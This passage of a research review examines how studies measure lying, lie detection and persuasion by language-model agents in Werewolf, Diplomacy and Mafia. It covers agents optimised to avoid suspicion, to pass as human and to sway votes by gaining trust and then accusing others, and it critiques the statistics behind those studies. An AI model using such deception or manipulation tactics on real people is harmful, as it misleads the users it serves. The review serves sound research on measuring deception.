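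Agarwal and colleagues say that the villagers were reporting cautious omissions and hedges. This is plausible, because almost any short statement leaves something out. The question may also have led to these reports, because a model that has to check each remark for four kinds of deception will probably find one. The researchers acknowledge that asking agents to assess themselves may change their behaviour.

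Listeners often disagreed with these reports. According to the published counts, they flagged as deceptive 57% of the judgements in which the speaker had admitted deception and 44% of those in which the speaker had claimed honesty. Overall, they were right 57% of the time. Speakers had admitted deception in 72% of the judgements, so a listener who called everything deceptive would have been right 72% of the time.

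The published numbers have other problems. In their summary, Agarwal and colleagues report 7,320 statements and a 31% deception rate for wolves, but their results cover 324 statements and give a rate of 76%. They also conclude that omissions tend to escape notice while fabrications get caught, but in their own figures an average of 57.5% of listeners flagged an omission and 40.1% flagged a fabrication. *WOLF* is more useful for its design than for its estimates of how often models lie.

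### When people mark their own lies

Human players can also label their own messages. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) collected such labels in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves together, so a player can promise support and attack instead. Senders marked whether each message was truthful and receivers marked whether they believed it, giving two labels for each of 17,289 messages.

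This design treats the sender's intention as the ground truth and the receiver's mark as a separate measure of suspicion. With both, researchers can tell which lies worked and which honest messages were not believed. The sender's label can also cover cases that the One Night rulebook leaves out. If Cleo says "Ana is a werewolf" while believing it is probably false, she can mark it as a lie, although she is not certain.

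It is less clear whether she would mark it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a later Diplomacy study, notes that some bargains rely on omission as well as outright lies, and players may differ over whether an omission counts. Bond and DePaulo (2006) argue in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* that people condemn other people's lies but see their own as harmless editing or a practical necessity. If they are right, human senders may report too few lies, whereas the agents in *WOLF* seem to have reported too many.

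A researcher could combine the two approaches in Werewolf, using the rulebook to check statements about roles and night actions, and the speaker's report to judge opinions and true but misleading statements. Cases where the two disagree would be worth having a human read. For example, a wolf who marks "I am a villager" as honest has probably misunderstood the question or forgotten its role.

### How well people detect lies

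Many researchers would like to avoid these difficulties by asking people which statements seem deceptive. Psychologists have tested people's ability to detect lies for decades and found it only slightly better than chance. Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

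The judges tended to believe what they heard. The groups differed more in how readily they suspected people than in how well they distinguished lies from truths. Groups that caught more lies usually also accused more honest speakers (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was -0.53).

An agent whose lies attract more suspicion is not necessarily a worse liar, since its listeners may be more suspicious in general. A fair comparison must also account for how often the same listeners suspect the agent's true statements. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, a difference of only 8 percentage points.

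Raters' suspicions are even less useful when lies are rare. Most of the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths. If only 100 of the 1,000 statements in a set of Werewolf games were lies, raters as accurate as the judges in the experiments would label 47 of the lies and about 350 of the 900 truths as deceptive. Only about 12% of the statements labelled deceptive would be lies, compared with 10% of all statements.

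When raters share a false belief, averaging more of their scores makes the result more stable but not more accurate. Adding raters would help if they made different mistakes, but people share ideas about what liars look like. Bond and DePaulo describe a worldwide stereotype of the liar who fidgets and avoids eye contact.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (r = 0.59). This association is a particular problem for AI agents. Ben's broken grammar might make him look guilty even if he were a villager. If training makes an agent more fluent, raters may suspect it less although it lies just as often. A study that measured deception by suspicion would then wrongly report that the agent had become more honest.

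### Would experienced players do better?

Experience in catching lies generally seems to help little. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. Neither confidence nor experience was significantly related to accuracy, so a rater's certainty that a speaker is lying is no reason to give that rating extra weight.

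Science News' *Lie defectives* reports Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman's view that a minority of people are very good at detecting particular kinds of lies, as when police officers judge lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree, arguing that tests with only a few judgements make some people look exceptional by luck.

Skilled Werewolf players could still beat 54%, because the game gives them much more evidence. In a typical experiment in Bond and DePaulo's collection, a judge saw each stranger for less than a minute, with no training and nothing to compare the statement with. A Werewolf player can compare a claim with earlier speeches, votes and deaths. When Ana and Cleo both claim to be the only seer, everyone can tell from the claims alone that at least one of them is lying. *Should I Trust You?* suggests a similar advantage in Diplomacy, where skilled players learn to recognise offers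 that are too good to be true, which typical players struggle to do.

The 54% figure is thus a poor prediction of how accurately experts would judge a full game log, but it is a strong reason to test them before relying on their judgement. A researcher could give them logs with the roles hidden and include role claims that the server can verify as true or false. The share of false claims they flag, minus the share of true claims they flag, would show how well they distinguish lies from true claims.

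## Measuring whether talk persuades

A lie or an honest argument helps its speaker only if it changes what someone else believes or does. Raters can say how convincing a speech sounds to them, but a speech that sounds clumsy can still persuade a player, as Ben's did when it won Dev's vote in the five-player game. To measure persuasion, researchers have to look at how the listeners respond. They also have to compare that response with what the listeners would have done if the speaker had said nothing, which a game log does not show.

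### What listeners would have done anyway

Suppose a speaker urges five listeners to vote out Hugo, and four of them do. That looks like a success rate of 80%. But suppose a moderator had also asked each listener privately, just before the speech, how they meant to vote:

| Listener | Intended vote before the speech | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hugo | Hugo |
| 2 | Hugo | Hugo |
| 3 | Hugo | Hugo |
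| 4 | Iris | Hugo |
| 5 | Iris | Iris |

Three of the five listeners already supported voting out Hugo before the speech, and four did afterward, so the speech gained at most one vote. That change can be reported as a rise of 20 percentage points, from 60% to 80%, or as winning over 50% of the two listeners who had disagreed.

Even listener 4 may have changed their mind for some other reason, such as thinking again about yesterday's votes. The effect of the speech on a listener is

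$$P(\text{votes for Hugo} \mid \text{speech}) - P(\text{votes for Hugo} \mid \text{no speech})$$

Nobody can observe how a listener who heard a speech would have responded without it, which is called the counterfactual problem. With people, researchers can choose at random which groups hear the speech and compare the groups' average responses. With AI agents, they can save the game just before the speech and continue from that point several times, with and without the speech.

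When Watanabe and Kano's agent called for votes as a wolf in the 13-player AIWolf games, only two of its targets were eliminated, and neither elimination is clear evidence of persuasion. One happened without any help from the village. In the other, several players had voiced doubts about the target early in the game, and suspicion had been growing before the agent joined in.

The agent's better record as the possessed in five-player games is also hard to interpret, because it may be due mostly to a false claim. In the successful games, the agent typically began the day by claiming to be the seer and accusing the player it believed was the real seer. Others grew suspicious of that player during the discussion, and the agent called for the vote in its last speech.

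### Counting the votes that follow

The cheapest measure is how often other players vote as the speaker wanted. Zhang and colleagues used a version of it to train their agents, comparing the aim that an agent had privately recorded for each message with what the other players did next. The influence score for a game is an average over its $N$ messages:

$$R_{inf} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} m(u_k, A_k, z)$$

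Here $u_k$ is the aim of message $k$, $A_k$ is what the other players did afterwards, $z$ is the true roles, and $m$ scores how much those actions favored the agent. For a village agent, $m$ depends on whether others follow it in voting out a wolf. A villager who persuades everyone to vote out an innocent player gets no credit, so the score mixes influence with being right.

After training, the village agents played 100 games against each of nine other models, which played the wolves. Other players followed the agents' intended vote between 58% and 73% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often those players would have voted that way anyway. That rate could be high because the same trained model played every villager and all its copies read the same public discussion, so two copies could easily suspect the same player independently.

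They also ran two narrower experiments. In One Night Werewolf, they trained a Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and tries to protect them. The Minion picked an innocent player and earned a reward when the others voted for that player. Over training, the rate at which votes hit the chosen player rose by 2.1% to 28.7%, depending on the model. But a Minion could raise this rate without persuading anyone, by learning to pick a player the others already suspect.

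The Avalon experiment deals with this problem better. The other players first voted on a proposed team without hearing the trained agent, then heard its message and voted again. Over training, the share of votes that ended as the agent wanted rose by between 10.6% and 21.3% across five models, and more of the other players moved in its direction between the two votes. Some players probably change their vote the second time whatever they hear, but they would do so at the start of training too, so this can't easily explain the rise.

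Zhang and colleagues concede that their measures do not identify why other players followed an agent. The agent might succeed through evidence, clarity, repetition or confidence, or by exploiting a quirk of the model receiving its messages. Some models wrote longer messages as they improved, but others improved with little change in length, so length alone does not explain the gains.

### Asking before and after

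*Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024) had already used the two-vote design to measure how much a leader sways the group. In some versions of Werewolf, one player is the Sheriff in addition to having a secret role. The Sheriff decides the order of speaking, then sums up the discussion and recommends a vote. In each seven-player game, the model under test was the Sheriff and GLM-3, a Chinese model, played the other six. Du and Zhang ran 30 games for each of eight models.

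Their first measure, Ratio, concerns trust in the Sheriff. Before voting, each player guesses the others' roles and says how confident it is, and the software turns these answers into reliability scores from 1 to 10. Ratio is the average score the other players give the Sheriff, divided by the average score they give one another. If they rate the Sheriff 7 and each other 6, Ratio is about 1.17.

For the second measure, Decision Change (DC), players commit to a provisional vote before the Sheriff's speech and cast their real vote after it. DC is the share of players who switch to the Sheriff's own choice, averaged over the days of the game. In the example with Hugo, DC would be 1/5, or 0.2.

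The model with the highest Ratio, GLM-4 (1.167), had a DC of only 0.113. Mistral-7B had the lowest Ratio (0.820) and the highest DC (0.151). Across all eight models, Spearman's rho between the two measures is about 0.07, so in these games the more trusted Sheriffs were not noticeably better at changing votes.

One reason may be that DC is very noisy. With GLM-3 as Sheriff, 55% of the other players changed their vote after the speech, but only 12.6% changed it to match the Sheriff's, which is 23% of the changes. If players simply voted again at random among four or five possible targets, a fifth to a quarter of their changes would match the Sheriff's choice. Du and Zhang may be right that the extra information in the Sheriff's speech caused the changes, but they did not have players vote twice with no speech in between, so most of GLM-3's score could be chance.

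Eight students who knew Werewolf also played five games each with six GLM-3 agents, one of which was the Sheriff. In a separate test of about 20 rounds, students played the Sheriff.

| Sheriff | Listeners | Ratio | DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-3 | GLM-3 | 1.054 | 0.126 |
| GLM-3 | Students | 1.341 | 0.083 |
| Students | GLM-3 | 1.231 | 0.226 |

The students trusted the model Sheriff more than the other models did, but they followed it less. The samples are very small, and games ended early if the student was eliminated, so a DC of 0.083, or about one vote in twelve, may represent only a few changed votes. The higher figure for student Sheriffs is encouraging for human persuaders, though it measures only their influence on models.

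Du and Zhang also compared the students' reliability scores for the agents with the scores the agents gave one another, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.233. They take this as partial support for using models' trust scores in their simulations. This support is weak because the models' ranking of who is trustworthy accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the students' ranking.

Votes are a coarse measure, because a listener can become much more suspicious of one player and still vote for another. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured beliefs instead. They collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, drawn from 200 Werewolf games between language models. A model in a villager's position read the game up to the message and rated both the accuser and the target from -3 (surely village) to +3 (surely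 wolf). It then read the message alongside its earlier ratings and reported how far each belief had shifted, again from -3 to +3. They tested forty versions of openly available models.

A villager's direct accusation raised suspicion of the target by 0.98 on average, and a softer expression of suspicion raised it by 0.49. This fits Watanabe and Kano's explanation that their agent failed because it hinted at suspicion instead of telling people whom to vote for. However, players may accuse more directly when they have better evidence, such as a seer's result, so the wording may not have caused the difference.

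Accusing somebody also made the accuser look more innocent. The size of the shift depended strongly on whether the listener already trusted the accuser:

| Listener's earlier view of the accuser | Shift against target, villager accusing | Shift against target, wolf accusing |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 |
| Neutral | +0.71 | +0.53 |
| Distrusted | +0.33 | +0.14 |

Once a model trusted a wolf, the wolf's accusations persuaded it as much as a villager's did. Larger models (at least 30 billion parameters) resisted wolves they distrusted, with an average shift of -0.12, but they believed trusted wolves as readily as smaller models did.

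Yang and colleagues asked each model to estimate how much an accusation had changed its view. Being asked about an effect may lead a model to report one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that showing the earlier rating may also anchor the answer. Repeating the procedure with an irrelevant message in place of the accusation would show how much of the shift comes from the question itself.

### Changing the wording alone

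A speech can persuade through its content or its style, and in ordinary games the two vary together. Watanabe and Kano separated them by having agents debate two plans without any details to argue from. Thirteen copies of GPT-4o discussed whether a company should choose "Plan 000" or "Plan 111" for training new staff. Four argued for one plan by inspiring trust and empathy, four argued for the other by raising anxiety and doubt, and five neutral agents voted at the end. The question was which plan to choose in half the discussions and which plan not to choose in the other half. The two groups also swapped plans, so a preference for either label could not explain the result.

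The 80 discussions produced 400 votes. The positive group won 168 of the 200 votes on which plan to choose, and the negative group won 177 of the 200 on which plan not to choose. Style therefore had a large effect when there were no facts to weigh, and the style that matched the question was more effective. Votes from the same discussion are not independent, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Werewolf players also have claims, votes and deaths to consider, which leaves less room for tone to influence them.

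Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested style within the game in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*. In their version of seven-player Werewolf, an agent first chooses a structured speech act, such as "recommend that player 2 vote against player 1", and then puts it into words. The other players see only the words, so the researchers could reword a speech without changing its speech act. They saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the day with one player's speeches reworded. They did this for every living player, which made 289 combinations of player and day.

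One experiment varied vocabulary and sentence structure. The simple version of one speech had a player "shut down the Seer's info", while the rich version had the player "stifle" it. A neutral version paraphrased the original at about the same level of complexity. The researchers also replayed every game day with the original wording, because DeepSeek, the model behind the agents, can give different answers to the same prompt.

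These unaltered replays changed 14.2% of the other players' votes. Without them, Li and colleagues could easily have mistaken this randomness for an effect of style. The table shows the differences between versions in how many votes changed, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Difference in votes changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple minus original | +2.1 | -0.7 to 4.8 |
| Neutral minus original | -2.1 | -4.5 to 0.2 |
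| Rich minus original | +1.8 | -0.8 to 4.6 |
| Simple minus neutral | +4.2 | 1.3 to 7.3 |
| Rich minus neutral | +3.9 | 1.2 to 6.5 |

The apparent effects in the last two rows come from a set of 15 tests. If style made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold. None passed after correction for multiple testing. Part of the gap arises because the neutral version changed slightly fewer votes than the original. The measure also counts votes that changed in any direction, so even a firm effect of four points would not mean that the speaker had become more persuasive.

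Trust in the speaker, on a scale from 1 to 10, hardly changed. The intervals lay within 0.03 points of zero, which rules out any effect large enough to matter in these games.

A second experiment made the speaker blunt or friendly, either towards everyone or depending on how much the speaker trusted the listener. Differences in how many votes changed ranged from -1.4 to +1.0 points, and every interval included zero. Friendliness towards everyone may have slightly reduced trust among villagers (by 0.08 points), but this was one of several exploratory checks.

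Rewording can accidentally change the message. Li and colleagues dropped one polite style, hinting, because the two researchers who checked it both judged the meaning intact in only 8% of cases. One accusation became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." The figures for the blunt and friendly styles, which they kept, were 70% and 85%. The simple wording was also always grammatical, so the experiment does not cover speech like Ben's. It also does not test whether better arguments persuade, since the arguments stayed the same.

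### Persuading and winning

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, report that language models inclined to persuade won less often at Werewolf than models inclined to accommodate others. The reverse might be expected if talk matters in these games. The researchers gave 12 models a 70-item questionnaire about situations such as negotiating and public speaking, and scored the answers from 0 (always accommodates others) to 100 (always tries to persuade). The models then played eight-player Werewolf in random roles. Those nearer the persuasive end won 40% to 51% of their games, and those nearer the compliant end won 54% to 57%.

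The questionnaire records a model's answers about what it would do, and He and colleagues did not measure whether a model's talk changed anyone's vote or belief in the games. All the models scored between 86.0 and 94.6, so the "compliant" ones were only slightly less assertive than the rest. The models also wrote 60 of the questionnaire's 70 items. Each win rate is based on 72 games, so its margin of error is about 11 points, which is larger than most of the differences between win rates.

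He and colleagues also argue that a compliant manner helps wolves to hide. They assigned roles to particular models in six arrangements of 20 games each. Wolves won 45% of games in each of two arrangements with compliant wolves, but 10% in each of two with persuasive ones. Other differences between the models could explain the gap. The published scores for guessing roles imply that the wolves in both 10% arrangements were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, which are older than most of the other models. The scores also imply that the two most compliant models, GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5, were the wolves in one of the 45% arrangements and in another, against a different village, where wolves won only 20%.

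Twenty people took a version of the questionnaire and generally scored as more compliant than the models. Twelve qualified for the games, partly by scoring at least 35, a cutoff that excluded the most compliant people. They played 20 games, each with one person and seven models. The village won 7 of 10 games when the person was on its side, and the wolves won 8 of 10 when the person was a wolf. According to He and colleagues, this is consistent with the games between models, where the corresponding win rates were 90% and 45%, but ten games per side are too few to confirm or contradict that. The listeners were also nearly all models.

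Persuading other players of the wrong thing can also lose games. Zhang and colleagues prompted untrained village agents to plan their influence on others. This cut the village's win rate from 21% to 12% for the small model Qwen3-4B. When the prompt also made the agents write down whom they suspected, the win rate rose to 34%. For another model, planning influence alone helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that influence helps only when the player has a sound idea of whom to accuse.

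The clearest case of winning without much persuasion comes from the negotiation game Diplomacy. In 2022, Meta's researchers published Cicero, a program that negotiates in ordinary English and plays well against people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, asked whether Cicero won through its talk or its tactics. They ran 24 games, each with two to four players recruited from Diplomacy forums and copies of Cicero in the other seats.

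Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. It also averaged more territory than people did with each of the seven starting countries.

To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. An attempt succeeded if the listener made a suggested move that they had not already planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. Both made attempts in about 8% of their messages, which works out to roughly 180 attempts between people and 560 by Cicero.

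A program found these cases by translating messages into moves. When the researchers checked a sample, 81% of the cases it had flagged were real, and it had found 72% of the real ones. It looked back only one message, so it could miss a player who was persuaded over a long conversation. The design also has no rounds without talk, so it can't rule out that a listener would have chosen the suggested move anyway. Such cases would inflate the success rates of both people and Cicero, and would not obviously favour people.

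A more serious difficulty is that the players knew some opponents were programs and became good at spotting them. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Cicero's lower success rate may therefore reflect players' distrust of a machine as much as weak arguments.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much Cicero's messages affect its results. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, some copies could send full messages, some only messages about moves, and some only random messages from old games. The best condition gained 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count towards winning) than random messages, with an interval from -0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. At least in games against copies of itself, Cicero's results depended far more on which country it played than on what it said.

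### From model listeners to people

Success in the Diplomacy games also depended heavily on the listener. The human players succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, but only 8.6% of their attempts to persuade Cicero. Testing them only on Cicero would have made them seem like poor persuaders, and less effective than Cicero is with people.

Style, however, could affect people more than it affects models. DeepSeek agents barely reacted to a change of vocabulary, but Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which readers rated authors who wrote bureaucratic prose as more knowledgeable and judged rhyming sayings more accurate. An agent that learned to persuade models might never discover that style affects people. It might also learn tricks that work only on models, such as gaining a listener's trust early and then accusing whomever it likes. Yang and colleagues found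 that this works on models, but they didn't test people or any of the leading commercial models.

An agent's influence over other models is weak evidence that it can influence people. Testing it on models can show that its messages have some effect, and can screen out agents that fail to influence even those models. Zhang and colleagues say that their own agents' success against many models does not establish that they would succeed with people.

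Researchers use language models as listeners mainly because they are cheaper than human participants. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) notes that studies with people are often costly and noisy, while simulations with language models have trouble reproducing realistic strategic decisions. A small study with people could still measure whether an agent's speech changes votes. Players would privately record how they meant to vote just before the agent's turn, and in a random half of the games the software would replace the agent's speech with a neutral remark of the same length. The effect of the speech would be the difference between the two halves in how many players switched to the agent's target.

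## People playing against and alongside AI agents

People who play in the same game as an agent can question it, test it and change their approach as they learn its habits. Suppose an agent waits before claiming to be the seer. A rater reading the log can only judge the claim weak, but another player can ask why a real seer would have waited, and may decide how to vote based on the agent's answer or silence. People who play ten games with the same agent may also stop falling for a lie that worked in the first.

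Collecting this kind of evidence takes a lot of people's time. A game with nine people produces only one result, so most studies have few games. The players' skill also varies, and a win against beginners means less than a win against experts. Some agents are also too slow for people to wait for. *MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a One Night Werewolf agent that searches for the statement likely to draw the least suspicion. A search of 500 steps took about 8 seconds when a small, purpose-built model predicted the other players' beliefs, but a search of 200 steps took more than ten minutes when Gemini 2.0 Flash made the predictions.

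### One person among several agents

The design that needs the fewest human players fills every seat but one with agents. Du and Zhang's students played in games like this. *A Study of AI Agent Commitment in One Night Ultimate Werewolf* (Eger and Martens, 2019) used the design before language models could hold a discussion. Its players picked from a fixed list of statements and questions, one per turn for seven turns. Each person played with four agents that all followed the same rule about changing their story. "Capricious" agents switched whenever they found a better plan, "balanced" agents switched only if the new plan beat the old plan's original score, and "fanatical" agents never switched.

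Seventy-one people finished at least one game and answered questions about it. The average ratings of the three kinds of agent did not differ significantly, but the spread of some ratings did. People tended to believe either all of a fanatical agent's statements or none of them, probably because a fixed story works well until somebody contradicts it. These extremes were less common in games with balanced agents.

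In written comments, eight people complained that fanatical agents ignored questions, compared with four for balanced agents and three for capricious ones. Nine found the capricious agents' votes confusing, and seven said the same of the balanced agents. The agents based their votes on private estimates of each player's role, which they never fully explained. These counts are rough, because only 21 to 26 people commented on each kind of agent. After the game, players also reported which statements they had believed, but hindsight could have affected their memory.

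Wu and colleagues allowed free-form speech and used more players per game. Thirteen people played 200 nine-player games, each with one person and eight agents. Four agents used GPT-4 and four used the small model, all with the Thinker. They left out models without the Thinker because these gave themselves away when playing as wolves, which spoiled the game for people. They also added a filter that rejected speeches that strayed from the Thinker's instructions.

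| Player | All games won | Won on village side | Won as wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Thinker | 46.9% | 37.3% | 65.0% |
| Small model with Thinker | 45.3% | 36.0% | 62.6% |
| Person | 40.5% | 35.3% | 59.4% |

People's lower overall win rate is partly bad luck. Wolves won most of the games and held a third of the seats, but the three figures for people are consistent only if people were wolves in about 22% of their games. If they had been wolves in a third of their games, they would have won about 43% overall. The remaining gap of about three points is well within the seven-point margin of error for 200 games.

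Wu and colleagues also conclude that their wolves fooled other agents more easily than they fooled people. As wolves, these two models won 74% to 81% of games without people, 12 to 19 percentage points more than they won with a person playing. People often found the wolves suspicious, for example because the wolves all voted for the same player.

A person could easily notice that pattern, but adding a person was not the only difference between the two sets of games. The games without people also included weaker models that lacked the Thinker, and Wu and colleagues say that one of these was too cautious in identifying wolves. Removing such villagers would have hurt the wolves even if no person had joined. The person also cast only one of nine votes. A fairer test would keep the same eight agents and alternate between a person and an agent in the ninth seat.

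Zhang, Xiao and colleagues counted the human player's votes separately, which measures more directly whether an agent avoids people's suspicion. Eight volunteers each played ten five-player games with agents chosen at random from five kinds. MultiMind won 42.2% of its games, the second-best agent, which had learned discussion tactics through reinforcement learning, won 40.6%, and people won 40.0%. MultiMind also received the fewest votes from people, 0.19 per game, compared with 0.32 for the simplest agent.

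A person voting at random among four agents would give each an average of 0.25 votes per game. The 80 games had 320 seats for agents, so each kind of agent filled about 64. MultiMind received about 12 votes from people, compared with the 16 expected from random voting, a difference that could easily be luck. Its lead over the runner-up was about one win and two votes. MultiMind received readings of people's facial expressions and tone of voice, whereas people saw the agents' emotions only as written labels.

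*CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports a similar test with 16 volunteers, who each played five games of five-player Werewolf with four agents. The CaM-Wolf agent had the highest win rate of the agents and received the fewest votes, both overall and from people. Sixteen volunteers are a more representative sample than eight, but the total is again only 80 games. The volunteers also ranked three ways of communicating, including typed text and an avatar they could watch and hear. An agent that people trust in writing may seem less trustworthy when it speaks, so results from one interface may not apply to another.

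### One agent among people

When an agent plays with one person and several other agents, it talks mostly to machines. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, also tested an agent playing only with people. They recruited 160 people for seven-player Werewolf and randomly assigned each to play ten games in a row, either at a table where a single person or agent joined six copies of the researchers' agent or at one where a single person or agent joined six people.

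In the researchers' agent, a language model proposes several different actions and a separately trained program chooses one. They compared it with a plain agent, whose language model proposes a single action and takes it. Each win rate below comes from 100 games:

| Player tested | Village side, with six agents | Wolf, with six agents | Village side, with six people | Wolf, with six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
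| Plain agent | 25% | 61% | 29% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 30% | 70% | 36% | 67% |
| Person | 28% | 67% | 38% | 66% |

The trained agent did about as well as a person at both kinds of table, which Xu and colleagues call human-level performance. The margin of error for the difference between two of these win rates is about 13 points, so the results make a large gap unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. As a wolf among people, the trained agent had a win rate 13 points higher than the plain agent's, which is about the largest difference that chance alone would plausibly produce. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person played several games.

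Equal win rates are also weak evidence that the agent talks as well as a person. The other six players have most of the influence on who wins, so replacing a good speaker with a mediocre one might lower the team's win rate by only a few percentage points.

The people in these games knew which players were agents. Diplomacy players who recognised Cicero suspected it of lying more often, and Werewolf players may have distrusted the agent in the same way. They may also have ignored it and argued among themselves. Any such reactions would affect the win rates but can't be identified from win rates alone. Recording how often people answered the agent, accused it or voted with it would help to distinguish an agent that contributed to its wins from one that won because of its teammates.

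Wu and colleagues did not test an agent in a group made up mostly of people, because people's strategies and ways of speaking vary so much. Xu and colleagues handled this variation by including many people, which works but makes the experiment much larger.

### Experts against a team of agents

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their agent, MaKTO, against 14 skilled players, each of whom had played more than 1,000 games of Werewolf. MaKTO first learned from 331 games in which experienced players had written down their reasoning. It then played against a varied pool of models, and the researchers trained it on which of its individual actions and speeches were good or bad, not just on who won.

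In 20 nine-player games, copies of MaKTO played one side and people played the other. MaKTO won 5 of 10 games as the village and 7 of 10 as the wolves. Ye and colleagues conclude from this 60% win rate that it is on a par with high-level human players.

For a sample this small, Wilson's formula gives a better 95% interval than the simple margin of error:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

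Here $p$ is 0.6, $n$ is 20 and $z$ is 1.96. The top of the fraction is 0.696 ± 0.235 and the bottom is 1.192, so the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. MaKTO could be clearly worse than these players or much better. If MaKTO and the players were evenly matched, it would still win at least 12 of 20 games about a quarter of the time. The intervals for each side are wider, at 24% to 76% for the village and 40% to 89% for the wolves, so the results do not show that MaKTO lies better than it detects lies.

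When one model plays every member of a team, there are no human teammates to make up for its weak play. But copies of the same model may interpret a discussion the same way and agree on a vote easily, which would give them an advantage over a team of different people.

Ye and colleagues also ran 30 games that mixed two to seven people with several kinds of agent. MaKTO won 61.8% of its appearances, people won 54% on average, and three players finished ahead of MaKTO. The reported uncertainty for MaKTO is 8.3 points, which matches one standard error for 21 wins in 34 appearances. A 95% interval would extend about 16 points in each direction and easily include the people's average.

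One published game against people shows how skilled players can exploit an agent's habits. Three people played the wolves, and MaKTO played the six villagers. On the first night the wolves attacked one of their own, Player 7, and the witch used her only antidote to save that player. MaKTO's training had rewarded witches for saving somebody on the first night, and MaKTO always did so in a separate set of games against GPT-4o. Wolves who expect this can make one of their own look like a victim and get the witch to waste the antidote.

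The next day, the real seer said it had checked Player 9. The log shows a check on Player 8, so the agent may have misreported its own result. Player 7 then claimed to be the seer, vouched for the witch, and advised her and the guard on what to do that night. The witch found Player 7 more convincing, partly because the real seer's speech was brief and gave no such advice. The village voted out the real seer.

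MaKTO recovered. The village voted out Player 7 the next day, the witch poisoned a second wolf, and the village caught the third after a failed claim to be the guard.

### Telling people from machines

Ye and colleagues also asked each person to judge whether each of the other players was a human or an AI. People identified GPT-4o as an AI 76.6% of the time and MaKTO 48.9% of the time. Ye and colleagues describe MaKTO's rate as below chance and conclude that it passed a specialised Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a person.

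But chance is 50% only if the judges call half of all players machines. Judges who assume that most players are people would reach a much lower figure by guessing. The figure for MaKTO therefore needs a second one beside it, the rate at which the same judges called real people machines. In this table, the rates for people are invented:

| MaKTO called a machine | People called machines | What this would mean |
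|---|---|---|
| 49% | 10% | Judges can often tell MaKTO from a person |
| 49% | 49% | Judges cannot tell them apart |
| 49% | 65% | Judges find MaKTO more human than real people |

Ye and colleagues' table gives rates for four agents but none for people, so it does not show which agent's rates are closest to human rates.

The comparison between agents is more informative, because a general tendency to suspect machines should affect all of them. The 28-point gap suggests that MaKTO was harder to recognise than GPT-4o. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o appeared only in the mixed games. In the other games, all of a person's opponents were copies of MaKTO, so a person who had decided about one may have given the same answer for the rest. Ye and colleagues did not tell players beforehand that AI was present, but being asked the question would have made them wonder in every later game.

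An agent that seems more human does not necessarily win more often. Ye and colleagues tested a version of their agent that had learned only from the experts' games and other written material, without the later training against other models. People identified it as an AI 53.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for an agent that combined a trained decision-maker with a language model, as Wu and colleagues had done. Yet the two agents had almost the same average win rates in a tournament between AI teams, at 54.6% and 55.0%. Imitating experts seems to have made the first agent much harder to recognise as an AI without making it a stronger player than the second. A weak agent could also pass a Turing test by making the kinds of mistakes that people make.

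Another version of the test tells people that exactly one player is a machine and asks them to find it. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, did this after each of 21 games of Mafia, in which 64 people played in groups that each included one agent. People picked the right player 59.6% of the time, about four times as often as they would have by guessing. The average game had about eight players, so a guess among the other seven would be right only about 15% of the time. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless say that players struggled to detect the agent. People did miss it in four cases out of ten, which is respectable for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

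*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes DoppelBot, a game in which the players' only goal is to identify the AI agents. At a summer camp, groups of three middle-school students chatted with three agents that impersonated them, and after each 100-second round the students voted for a suspected machine. On the first day, 79.3% of their votes were correct. For the second day, the researchers gave the agents more information about each student's writing style and interests, and the agents' messages became more similar to the students'. The students' accuracy still rose to 86.7%.

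These figures are less impressive when compared with chance. Three of the five other players were machines at the start, so a random vote would be correct 60% of the time. Each student could also easily spot the agent impersonating them. The improvement was uncertain in a simple comparison of the two days (p = 0.10), but a more detailed analysis of 215 votes also found that students did better on the second day.

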